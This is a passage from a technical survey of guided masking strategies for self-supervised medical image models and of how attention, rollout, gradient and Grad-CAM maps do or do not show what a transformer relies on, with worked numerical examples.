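Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mask What Matters*, start from a description in words and turn it into a mask in five steps:

1. A language model describes what, say, a tumour typically looks like in a brain MRI. A short phrase naming the target can replace the description.
2. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on pairs of scientific images and texts, converts the scan and the description into vectors that can be compared.
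3. A saliency method gives each location a weight between 0 and 1, by maximising MI(*z*ᵢₘ, *z*ₜₓₜ) − *γ* MI(*z*ᵢₘ, *I*). Here *I* is the scan, *z*ᵢₘ and *z*ₜₓₜ are the vectors for the scan and the text, and MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term keeps what the scan shares with the description, and the second discards the rest.
4. A clustering algorithm splits the pixels into a high-weight and a low-weight group, and the program keeps the largest connected areas of the high-weight group.
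5. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, redraws the outline of each area. Because these outlines are rough at the edges, the program replaces them with a box and a margin around it.

During training, the program hides most patches inside the box and few or none outside. The attribution map in step 3 explains why BiomedCLIP matches this scan to this description. It is not computed from the network being trained.

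### Vessels and retinas

An angiogram is an X-ray taken after an injection of dye that makes the blood vessels visible. *VasoMIM* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds the vessels with the Frangi filter, a formula from 1998 that responds to tube-like shapes. The filter smooths the image at several scales and uses second derivatives to measure how sharply the brightness curves in each direction. The brightness curves strongly across a vessel and hardly at all along it. The filter needs no training, so its output is close to a texture map, except that the formula is based on what a vessel looks like.

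Each patch *i* then gets a weight

*f*ᵢ = (vessel pixels in patch *i*) / (vessel pixels in the whole image)

and the program draws a share *β* of the masks according to these weights and the rest at random. The share rises steadily from 0 at the start of training to 0.5 at the end. With 196 patches and half of them hidden, the last epoch has 49 masks drawn by vessel content and 49 drawn at random. A second component adds a penalty when the vessels in the reconstructed image differ from those in the original.

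*Where to Predict in Retinal OCT?* (Feng, Lau and Thakoor, 2026) studies masking in optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina in cross-section as a narrow band between dark areas. It uses I-JEPA, a training method that hides rectangles and predicts a teacher network's features for them, and compares uniform placement of the rectangles with four guided policies. The first places rectangles along a band estimated from brightness alone, and the second places them on a retina outlined by a segmentation network. The third shapes the hidden regions to match the anatomy, and the fourth covers as much tissue as possible while leaving a set fraction visible.

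### Gains over random masking

In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For nodules, AUC compares malignant cases with benign ones.

| Method | Task and measure | Encoder | Random masks | Guided masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttMask | Objects in photographs, accuracy | Frozen | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| DAGMaN | Malignant lung nodules in CT, AUC | Fine-tuned | 0.859 | 0.895 |
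| Wang and colleagues | Brain tumour types in MRI, accuracy | Fine-tuned | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Lung cancer types in CT, accuracy | Fine-tuned | 94.4% | 97.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Pneumonia in children's X-rays, accuracy | Fine-tuned | 94.7% | 96.0% |
| VasoMIM, masks only | Vessel outlines, first dataset, Dice | Fine-tuned | 68.00% | 68.30% |
| VasoMIM, masks only | Vessel outlines, second dataset, Dice | Fine-tuned | 83.15% | 83.96% |
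| Retina, brightness band | Glaucoma, AUC | Frozen | 0.864 | 0.874 |
| Retina, segmented outline | Glaucoma, AUC | Frozen | 0.864 | 0.876 |

Guided masking scores higher in every row, but most of the comparisons change more than the position of the masks. DAGMaN's gain includes the effect of its noisy teacher, and when Jiang and colleagues trained it on voxel prediction alone, it scored 0.859, no better than the random baseline. Wang and colleagues hide about 40% of the image but 70% in their random baseline, which is probably fair because the baseline did best at 70% on chest CT. They also report the better of two prompt styles for each dataset, and with the other style the gains shrink to 0.2, 2.1 and 0.5 points. VasoMIM's gain of 0.30 points on the first dataset is about the same as the standard deviation between random seeds (0.29) that Huang and colleagues report for a plain MAE on that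 dataset.

In the best control, Feng and colleagues counted the hidden and visible patches that the brightness band produced in each image, then placed the same numbers uniformly. Matching the numbers raised the AUC by 0.26 points over ordinary random masking, with an interval that includes zero. Moving the rectangles onto the band added another 0.70 points (interval 0.30 to 1.11). This is decent evidence that position matters, but each policy had only one training run, all the runs started from the same checkpoint, and the researchers had looked at the test results repeatedly while choosing what to compare.

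More precise anatomy did not help. The anatomy-shaped regions matched random masking at epoch 50 but were 1.11 points behind at epoch 75, and the coverage policy was 1.68 points behind by epoch 100. VasoMIM scored lower than random masking when vessel content guided all the masks from the start (Dice 65.36 against 68.45). Huang and colleagues explain that this hides nearly every vessel patch, so the network has to reconstruct vessels from background that contains little information about them.

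### The case for leaving important regions visible

Lang, Braun and Valada (2026) argue for the opposite policy, in which the important regions mostly stay visible. Their paper on driving video, *Mask What Matters*, has the same main title as that of Wang and colleagues. They reason that a pedestrian fills only a small part of the frame. If the mask covers the pedestrian and little nearby gives a clue, many answers fit the gap equally well, and the network learns the general look of a street instead. Their method hides each salient patch with a probability of 30% and hides the other patches often enough to cover 60% of the frame. If a fifth of the patches are salient, the others are hidden 67.5% of the time. With a frozen encoder, this led to 25% fewer errors than random masking in keeping track of which road user was which. One of the saliency signals they tried uses Sobel filters, which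 ATMask uses to select patches to hide.

*Keep the Core*, the brain MRI paper that recommends leaving critical patches visible, identifies those patches using a trained segmentation network and its labels. It searches for the smallest set of patches where tiny changes to the pixels ruin the segmentation, then chooses patches to mask only from the rest. The paper's argument is about lesions, but its experiments segment fluid, grey matter and white matter. MO-MAE also keeps its preferred patches visible.

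Hiding the least attended patches has mostly done worse in direct comparisons. On photographs, it gave AttMask's worst result, 53.4% against 56.7% for random masks. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on lung tumours in CT, an earlier method that hides low-attention patches produced the least accurate outlines, below those of a convolutional network with no self-supervised pretraining. Neither result settles whether the approach suits small lesions, because an object in a photograph usually covers many patches and stays partly visible under the mask, while a lesion that fits in one patch is either visible or completely hidden. The successful methods also compromise, whether they favour hiding salient patches or keeping them visible. Lang and colleagues still hide some salient patches, DAGMaN leaves hints, and VasoMIM draws at least half of its masks at random.

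### When the map behind the mask returns as evidence

Errors in the guiding map carry over to the mask. Wang and colleagues compared their boxes with experts' outlines and found that only 30% of the boxed area lay on the annotated region in brain MRI, 37% in chest CT and 42% in chest X-rays. Most of the extra masking therefore fell on other tissue. This seems to reduce accuracy, because leaving out the SAM step, which mostly makes the boxes less precise, lowered the final scores by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The Frangi filter is also a rough guide, with a Dice score of 41% on one dataset when used alone to outline vessels. It probably marks catheters as vessels because they are tubular too, although Huang and colleagues do not test this.

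Such errors can depend on the disease. Feng and colleagues checked 300 training volumes and found that the brightness band disagreed grossly with the segmented retina in 6.5% of slices from eyes with glaucoma and 2.6% of slices from normal eyes. If the band is wrong in these slices, rather than the segmentation, its masks miss the retina more often in eyes with glaucoma. The network then gets a slightly different task for those eyes, even though it never receives a label.

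In attention-guided masking, errors in the mask come from the network's own attention. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes attention drawn to annotations in the corners of chest X-rays, and a mask based on such attention would often cover that text. The effect on the encoder is hard to predict. The student learns to predict the teacher's features for the masked text, which trains the encoder to represent the text well. But in AttMask the student also learns to match the teacher's summary of the image without seeing the text, which should make the summary less dependent on it.

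*Medical supervised masked autoencoders* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest example of circular evidence. The method is only partly self-supervised, because it trains the class token on diagnostic labels while the network learns to reconstruct pixels. It uses the class token's attention to choose which patches to hide, and updates that choice every 40 epochs. The paper presents the final attention maps, which concentrate on lesions, as evidence that this masking makes the model focus on diseased tissue.

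The model's attention chose the hidden regions for most of the training, so its agreement with them at the end is not independent confirmation. The comparison with a plain MAE, whose maps look scattered, is also weak evidence. Unlike a plain MAE's class token, this model's was trained on diagnoses, so the labels alone could explain the difference. The network might also learn shortcuts, because during pretraining it makes its diagnosis from the visible patches only. When the mask covers the lesion, it has to predict the disease from the rest of the image and might use a hospital's text marker to do so.

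Researchers could test whether a map merely follows the mask by training a second network with masks centred on an irrelevant area, such as one corner of the film. If the second network's attention then concentrated in that corner, a map that highlights a lesion after lesion-centred masking would be weak evidence that the model relies on the lesion. None of these papers reports such a control.

In the retinal study, Feng and colleagues became interested in masking the retina partly because of maps from an earlier glaucoma classifier, which they had pretrained with uniform masks and fine-tuned with labels. Removing features near the retina had changed the classifier's output in selected, correctly classified cases. The researchers state that these maps cannot show which mask is best. If maps from the new encoders also highlighted the retina, they would add little support to the earlier maps,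 which had helped motivate the new masking.

### Whether the mask changes what the model relies on

The best evidence that the choice of mask changes what a model relies on comes from photographs. Kakogeorgiou and colleagues froze encoders trained with different masks, added a linear classifier to each, and tested them on images with altered backgrounds. With random masks, accuracy was 75.3% when an object's background came from another image of the same class, and 60.4% when it came from a random class. This drop of 14.9 points measures how much a misleading background hurts accuracy. The drop was 13.9 points for AttMask and 15.9 points for the version that hides the least attended patches.

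Kakogeorgiou and colleagues conclude that AttMask reduces dependence on the background, but the change is only one point in each direction and is reported without error bars. Other results suggest that AttMask improved the encoder's use of both the object and its surroundings. With the object blacked out, AttMask's accuracy was 40.6%, compared with 34.9% for random masks. Its advantage over the standard masks grew from 1.3 to 3.5 points as the researchers blacked out up to 70% of each image, starting with the most salient parts. In a scan, better use of the surroundings could mean better use of anatomy or of a shortcut.

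For medical scans, the evidence consists mostly of example pictures. Jiang and colleagues show attention maps for a few patients with lung cancer. DAGMaN's attention is concentrated on the tumour, while AttMask's spreads over the lungs and chest. The figure also includes a reduced version of DAGMaN, but the text and caption identify it differently. Their entropy measurements compare masking policies on the same scans, but they measure how varied the attention heads are, not where the attention falls. *Pretext Matters* (2026) compares attention maps from DINOv3, a later version of DINO, with those from an MAE on ultrasound and pathology images, and finds that the MAE's are dispersed. The two models have different training objectives, so the difference cannot be attributed to masking alone.

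A brief search found no study that measures how attention or attribution maps differ between masking policies on the same medical scans. Feng and colleagues could run one because they already have encoders trained on the same retinal volumes under five policies, including one pair matched for the number of hidden and visible patches. They could cover the same retinal layers in each test scan and compare how much the glaucoma scores change between encoders.

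## Reading attention maps from a transformer

A typical attention map of a self-supervised encoder shows the attention weights from the class token to each patch in the last layer. Each weight reflects how well the class token's query matches that patch's key, and the weights on all tokens, including the class token itself, add up to 1.

### From weights to a heatmap

In *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification*, Liu, Georgescu and colleagues (2025) make attention maps in the usual way. They take the class token's attention weights on the patches from the last layer, average them over the heads, arrange them on the patch grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

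Averaging the heads can change which region looks important. Suppose one of twelve heads gives a weight of 0.24 to a patch with a nodule, another gives 0.60 to a patch with a text marker, and all other weights on these two patches are close to zero. In the average map, the nodule gets 0.02 and the marker 0.05, so the marker is brighter. A map of the first head alone would make the model appear to attend to the nodule.

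Enlarging an attention map to the size of the image adds detail that the network never computed. Each patch of 14 by 14 pixels has a single weight, and interpolation blends neighbouring weights into smooth contours. If a contour closely follows the edge of a small nodule, the match is therefore partly due to chance.

The colours usually show only relative values. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), a study of pathology slides, rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1 within each slide before displaying them. The top patch then has the brightest colour whether its weight was 0.5 or 0.001. Attention maps also leave out the class token's weight on itself, so an X-ray whose patches receive 90% of the attention can look the same as one whose patches receive 5%.

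### Why DINO made these maps popular

Attention maps became popular in self-supervised learning largely because of DINO. Caron and colleagues reported in 2021 that the class token's last-layer attention traced the outlines of objects in photographs, although the model was trained without labels. To measure this, they kept the most attended patches that together held 60% of the attention and compared the resulting mask with a reference outline using Jaccard similarity, the area two masks share divided by the area they cover together. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, DINO scored 45.9%, against 27.3% for a ViT trained with labels and 22.0% for a random baseline. They used the best of the six heads for each model and found that other heads picked out other objects or parts of objects.

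The maps also take little extra computation, because they use only numbers that the network already computes. Medical researchers took up the idea. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) write in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* that transformers provide "inherent attention matrices highlighting the most relevant input features".

DINO's attention maps overlap with object outlines, which makes them plausible, but Caron and colleagues did not test whether the outlined patches determined any output. The overlap therefore does not establish that the model relies on those patches. In their comparison, a small ViT trained with labels, whose maps followed outlines less closely, classified photographs slightly better than DINO with a linear head (79.8% against 77.0%), so a model can classify well without a tidy map. The result is also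 hard to apply to medical scans. The nearest thing to an object in a chest X-ray may be the lungs or the heart, and a map that outlines the lungs does not show whether the model has detected a pneumothorax.

### Attention rollout

By the last layer, each patch token carries information from other patches, so attention to a token is not the same as attention to the pixels at that position. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer, rollout averages the heads into one matrix *A*, whose row *i* holds the weights that token *i* gives to all tokens. It then computes

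*Â* = 0.5*A* + 0.5*I*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The identity term stands for the residual path, through which each token keeps its old vector and adds the result of attention to it. Finally, rollout multiplies the matrices across the layers, *R* = *Â*ᴸ … *Â*² *Â*¹, where the raised numbers label layers. The class token's row of *R* becomes the map.

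Take a network with two layers and three tokens: the class token, patch 1 and patch 2. In layer 1, suppose every token gives 0.2 of its attention to the class token, 0.2 to patch 1 and 0.6 to patch 2. Halving these weights and adding 0.5 on the diagonal gives *Â*¹:

| Token after layer 1 | Share from class token | Share from patch 1 | Share from patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
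| Patch 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Patch 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In layer 2, the class token gives 0.2 to itself, 0.6 to patch 1 and 0.2 to patch 2. The same adjustment turns this row into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying it by the table gives:

- patch 1: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.25
- patch 2: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35

The remaining 0.40 goes to the class token's own starting vector. The raw map of the last layer gives patch 1 three times the weight of patch 2. Rollout gives patch 2 more weight than patch 1, because much of patch 2's information had already moved into the other two tokens in layer 1.

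Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer text model that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the class token's last-layer attention and 0.71 with rollout. The correlation for raw attention varied widely by layer; it was 0.69 in the first layer and −0.11 in the third.

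This is an improvement on one easy task, but it may not carry over to larger models. Abnar and Zuidema measured importance with gradients and found that, on the small model, it had a correlation of 0.46 with last-layer attention and 0.54 with rollout. On a larger pretrained language model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.13.

Rollout also, by convention, gives attention and the residual path equal weight for every token, layer and network, although the real proportions depend on the lengths of the vectors that the network adds. With this equal split, only 1/4,096 of a token's starting vector passes through twelve layers by the residual path alone.

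Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, examine what the repeated multiplication does. Each multiplication averages rows together, so the rows of *R* can become increasingly alike. In the example above, any two rows overlap by 50% after layer 1. If all tokens in layer 2 attend as the class token does, the overlap rises to 75%. With enough such layers, the class token's rollout map would look almost the same as any patch's map. Biccari and colleagues found that the rows converged with depth in transformers trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements. They conclude that rollout describes how attention spreads but is not a faithful attribution, because it leaves out the value vectors, the normalisation steps and the small networks between attention layers.

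*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that attention matrices are part of the path by which information reaches the class token, whereas gradient-based maps are further removed from it. But the paper also notes that rollout does not depend on which class scores highest.

### A weight is not a contribution

An attention head multiplies each weight by a vector before it adds anything to the class token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head for token *i* as

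*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ)

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, *x*ⱼ is the incoming vector of token *j*, and *f*(*x*ⱼ) is its value vector after the head's output transformation. A large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing.

A small example shows how far attention weights and contributions can diverge. The last layer has one attention head, three patches and vectors of two numbers. The class token gives no weight to itself, and the example ignores normalisation and the small network that follows attention. A linear classifier uses the first number as the pneumothorax score and the second as the score for an enlarged heart.

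| Patch | Weight | *f*(*x*) | Added to pneumothorax score | Added to enlarged-heart score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | (0.02, 0.02) | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| B | 0.20 | (0, 3) | 0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | (2, 0) | 0.20 | 0 |

Patch A is by far the brightest in the attention map that both diagnoses share, but it adds only 0.014 to either score. Patch C, the darkest, supplies nearly everything this layer adds to the pneumothorax score, and patch B does the same for the enlarged heart score.

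The residual path makes the map even less informative. If the class token enters the last layer as the vector (2, 1), the final pneumothorax score is 2.214, of which 2 came from earlier layers. The last layer's attention weights don't show where that part came from. A map from an earlier layer doesn't show whether later layers amplify, cancel or leave unused what that layer added.

The example is extreme, and Kobayashi and colleagues provide some evidence of how often such cases occur. They analysed BERT, a language model with twelve layers of twelve heads, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at these positions tended to be short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so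 the short vectors largely cancelled out the large weights. For ordinary words it was −0.06, and within a typical head the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their average. Attention weights in BERT therefore mislead most at a few special tokens. The nearest counterpart in a ViT may be its high-norm tokens, which also draw large weights.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector removes one source of error but ignores the vector's direction. In the example, patch B has the largest weighted length but adds nothing to the pneumothorax score.

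### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language-model researchers argued over these questions before attention maps became common in medical imaging. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, held that attention weights explain a prediction faithfully only if they agree with other measures of importance and if different weights would lead to different predictions. They mainly tested recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then combine the results with a single attention layer.

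Neither requirement held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance was about 0.37, and the correlation between attention and the effect of removing each word was about 0.30. On a task of sorting newsgroup posts, both were below 0.15. Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that gave almost the same prediction. In one negative review, the original attention fell mainly on "waste". When they moved it to "was", the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

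Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose those weights separately for each text, independently of the part of the network that computes attention, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a prediction can have several valid explanations, and that attention can be one of them.

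To support this, they first retrained the networks with equal weights on every word. On two news tasks, F1, an accuracy measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 in one of them. They dropped these tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so learned attention weights did help there.

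Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to reproduce the original predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, though the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. To test whether the new weights were equally informative, they gave them to a simple model that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this model reached an F1 of 0.753 with the original attention, 0.503 with the imitator's and 0.404 with equal weights. The original attention had therefore highlighted words that were useful on their own. On an anaemia task, however, the imitator's weights worked just as well as the original ones.

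For someone reading a heatmap, the correlation results matter more than the finding that other weights could have produced the same prediction, which does not show that the actual weights had no effect. But if the weights correlate only weakly with how the prediction changes when a word is removed, a highlighted word is not reliable evidence that the prediction depends on it, and both sides accept this. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful account from attention, and conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

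When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that does not mix information between words, attention's correlation with gradients rose from about 0.37 to 0.65 on film reviews and from about 0.42 to 0.81 on anaemia. Attention is a better guide when each token still represents its own input. A ViT mixes information between tokens in every layer, so it is probably more like the recurrent network.

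*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested and notes that the earlier studies mostly used classifiers and measured sensitivity. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how the field has since moved towards changing attention heads directly and observing the effect on the output.

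### Slices of a scan and patches of a slide

A CT or MRI scan consists of many slices, and an encoder trained on 2D images can process only one at a time. The Medical Slice Transformer of Müller-Franzes and colleagues runs DINOv2 on each of 32 slices and collects one class-token vector per slice. A second, one-layer transformer combines these vectors through its own class token, and a linear layer predicts the diagnosis from the result.

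Its map multiplies the second transformer's attention weight on a slice by DINOv2's attention weight on a patch within that slice, which is taken from the last layer and averaged over the heads. A patch that dominates its own slice can therefore still look faint if the slice has a low weight. For example, a patch with a weight of 0.50 in a slice with a weight of 0.02 gets 0.01, while a patch with a weight of only 0.04 in a slice with a weight of 0.50 gets 0.02. The product leaves out the value vectors at both stages, and it too is the same for every class.

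Müller-Franzes and colleagues fine-tuned the DINOv2 encoder with diagnostic labels, so these maps do not describe the model as it was after self-supervised training alone. When they froze the encoder instead, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.62 for breast cancer in MRI and from 0.95 to 0.66 for malignant lung nodules in CT.

It is also unclear how much the slice weights matter. Replacing the second transformer with a plain average over slices lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.91 for breast cancer, from 0.95 to 0.92 for lung nodules and from 0.85 to 0.82 for torn knee cartilage. Only the breast cancer difference was statistically significant. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning, slice attention is a weak basis for explanation when a model without it performs almost as well. A radiologist rated the slice transformer's maps highly for finding the right slices, but this rating shows that the maps are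 plausible, not that the model relies on those slices.

Liu and colleagues use a similar product of slice and patch weights but keep the main encoder frozen and add small trainable adapters for each task. The adapters change the attention, so the map can differ between tasks, such as a liver task and a kidney task. When a single task covers several findings, as their chest CT task does, all the findings share one map.

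Pathology slides need a different arrangement. A digitised slide may contain billions of pixels, so the software cuts it into patches and an encoder, often a self-supervised one, turns each patch into a vector *h*ₖ. A second component, the aggregator, learns from slide-level labels how to combine the patches. *Multi-instance Learning as Downstream Task of Self-Supervised Learning-based Pre-trained Model* (2025) gives the usual formula, which comes from *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018). The aggregator computes a score for each patch,

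*u*ₖ = *w* · (tanh(*V* *h*ₖ) ⊙ sigm(*U* *h*ₖ))

and converts the scores into weights *a*ₖ = exp(*u*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ). The slide's representation is the weighted sum Σ *a*ₖ*h*ₖ. Here *w*, *V* and *U* are trained parameters, ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and sigm squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1 so that it acts as a gate.

The attention map shows how the aggregator learned from slide labels to weight the patches. This weighting is different from the query-and-key attention in a ViT. The map does not show which cells within a patch the encoder responded to, and two aggregators on the same frozen encoder can produce different maps.

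In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) warn that patches with little attention can still contribute substantially, because these networks contain non-linear steps. Their encoder learned from pairs of images and texts, so it is not self-supervised in the sense used here, but the warning concerns the aggregator, not the encoder.

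The same thing can happen without any non-linear step. In Sun and colleagues' formula for the image branch of their model, the score before its conversion to a probability is *s* = Σ *a*ₖ(*w* · *v*ₖ) + *b*, where *v*ₖ is the transformed vector of patch *k*, and *w* and *b* belong to the classifier. Consider a slide on which:

- one patch has a weight of 0.30 and *w* · *v* = −1, so it lowers the tumour score by 0.30;
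- one patch has a weight of 0.20 and *w* · *v* = 0.5, so it raises the score by 0.10;
- 5,000 patches have a weight of 0.0001 each and *w* · *v* = 2, so together they raise it by 1.00.

Attention weights are never negative, so the first patch is the brightest on the map even though it is evidence against a tumour. The 5,000 patches that supply most of the evidence for a tumour are nearly black. This may matter in practice, because the relevant features can extend over large areas of tissue or even the whole slide, as *SCALE* (2026) points out. *SCALE* adds that even a good map of where the evidence lies does not show which features of the tissue drove the decision.

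With a linear classifier, a simple remedy is to display *a*ₖ(*w* · *v*ₖ) instead of *a*ₖ. This gives an attribution map for one diagnosis that is exact for the aggregator, though still not for the pixels. *GCE-MIL* (2026) proposes a larger redesign after finding that existing attention-based slide models fail its criteria for evidence, which include sufficiency and necessity.

### Filtering the attention

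Some researchers try to improve attention maps rather than abandon them. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) argues that rollout blurs useful signals by averaging the heads. Its method computes a separate rollout for each head, then sets values to 1 if they are at least *K* standard deviations above that head's mean, and to 0 otherwise. For example, if a head's values have a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.002, then with *K* = 1 all values of 0.007 or more count equally and smaller ones are dropped. The final map is the sum of the filtered heads, each weighted by its highest value before thresholding.

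This design has two weak points. It multiplies head 3 of one layer by head 3 of the next as if they corresponded, but the numbering of heads is arbitrary and the network mixes their outputs after every layer. The threshold also adapts to each head's spread, so even a head with nearly uniform attention will usually have some values that exceed it. Only the weighting at the end limits the influence of such heads.

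Ayyar and colleagues tested the method on ViTs trained with labels to classify photographs, not on medical scans. They used deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore pixels in the order that the map ranks them and record the model's confidence. On photographs of Mexican buildings, filtering improved the deletion score from 0.345 for plain rollout to 0.323 (lower is better) and the insertion score from 0.848 to 0.867 (higher is better). On everyday scenes, each score changed by only 0.001. Similarity to maps of where people looked or pointed rose from 0.647 to 0.661 on the buildings and from 0.647 to 0.704 on the everyday scenes. Filtering therefore brought the maps for everyday scenes closer to the human ones with practically no gain in faithfulness.

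Filtering removes weak attention, but it cannot add information missing from the attention weights, such as the value vectors or the diagnosis in question. Ayyar and colleagues' second version takes the predicted class into account by multiplying the attention by gradients before filtering. On the buildings, it lowered the deletion score further, to 0.282, a larger improvement than filtering alone had achieved.

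## Attribution maps, with and without a diagnosis to explain

Attribution maps start from a chosen output, unlike attention maps. In a model with a diagnostic head, that output is usually the score *s* for one finding, or the probability computed from it.

### From the plain gradient to integrated gradients

The simplest attribution map is the gradient, ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ, computed for every pixel *x*ᵢ of a scan. It estimates how fast the score *s* would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The map has the same resolution as the scan. Its values can be positive or negative, so a map that shows only their size looks different from one that also shows their sign.

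Whether a map explains the score or the probability also matters when a model chooses among several diagnoses. The probability of a malignant tumour can rise because the malignant score rises or because the benign score falls. A map of the probability therefore includes evidence against the other diagnoses, which a map of the malignant score leaves out.

The plain gradient fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *F*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* produced the entire output. Similarly, a large pneumothorax might get almost no gradient from a classifier whose output is already near its maximum, because making the pneumothorax slightly more visible would barely change that output.

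Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the scan *x* with a baseline image *x*′ and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

attribution of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient, 0.5, times the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps and can use completeness to check whether it took enough steps.

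Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal, such as a black image for photographs. Black is a poor choice for some X-ray findings. Air appears dark on an X-ray, and a pixel as dark as the baseline gets zero attribution because *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero. The air in a pneumothorax could therefore look unimportant even if the model relied on it.

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline to explain the output of a network, trained with labels to grade diabetic eye disease, on a retinal photograph. The attributions concentrated on a few lesions and were positive around their edges and negative inside. A map that kept only positive values would show these lesions as rings, while a map of absolute values would show them as filled spots.

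Attribution methods can satisfy completeness and still divide the total differently. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output to *x*₁ because it is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. Switching the features on one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curved paths from baseline to scan also satisfy completeness, so the path is also a choice.

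### Grad-CAM on transformer tokens

Grad-CAM takes its gradients at an inner layer instead of at the pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, where a layer's output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. For each feature map *A*ₖ, the program averages the gradient of the score over all positions *p*, then uses these averages as weights:

*α*ₖ = mean over *p* of ∂*s*/∂*A*ₖ(*p*)

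map(*p*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*p*))

It then enlarges the result to the size of the scan. Taking the positive part removes regions that count against the diagnosis.

A ViT's patch tokens also form a grid, so each of their 768 numbers can serve as a feature map. But if the head uses only the class token, the last layer's output patch tokens don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, avoided this by using the class token's attention weights in the last layer, with each attention head as one feature map.

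This version of Grad-CAM can change how much each head counts, but it can't change how a head ranks the patches, except by reversing the order. The earlier three-patch example illustrates this, with a single head that gave patches A, B and C weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The table shows the results of different calculations using those weights. The gradient of a score with respect to an attention weight is how much the patch's value vector would raise that score per unit of attention.

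| Map | Pneumothorax: A, B, C | Enlarged heart: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM on attention | 0.47, 0.13, 0.07 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Gradient alone | 0.02, 0, 2 | 0.02, 3, 0 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.014, 0, 0.20 | 0.014, 0.60, 0 |

Grad-CAM still makes patch A the brightest for both diagnoses, although A contributes almost nothing to either. With twelve heads, Grad-CAM can emphasise a head that attends to the nodule over one that attends to a text marker, so its maps can differ between diagnoses. Multiplying each patch's attention by its gradient gives the patch's exact contribution in this simple layer.

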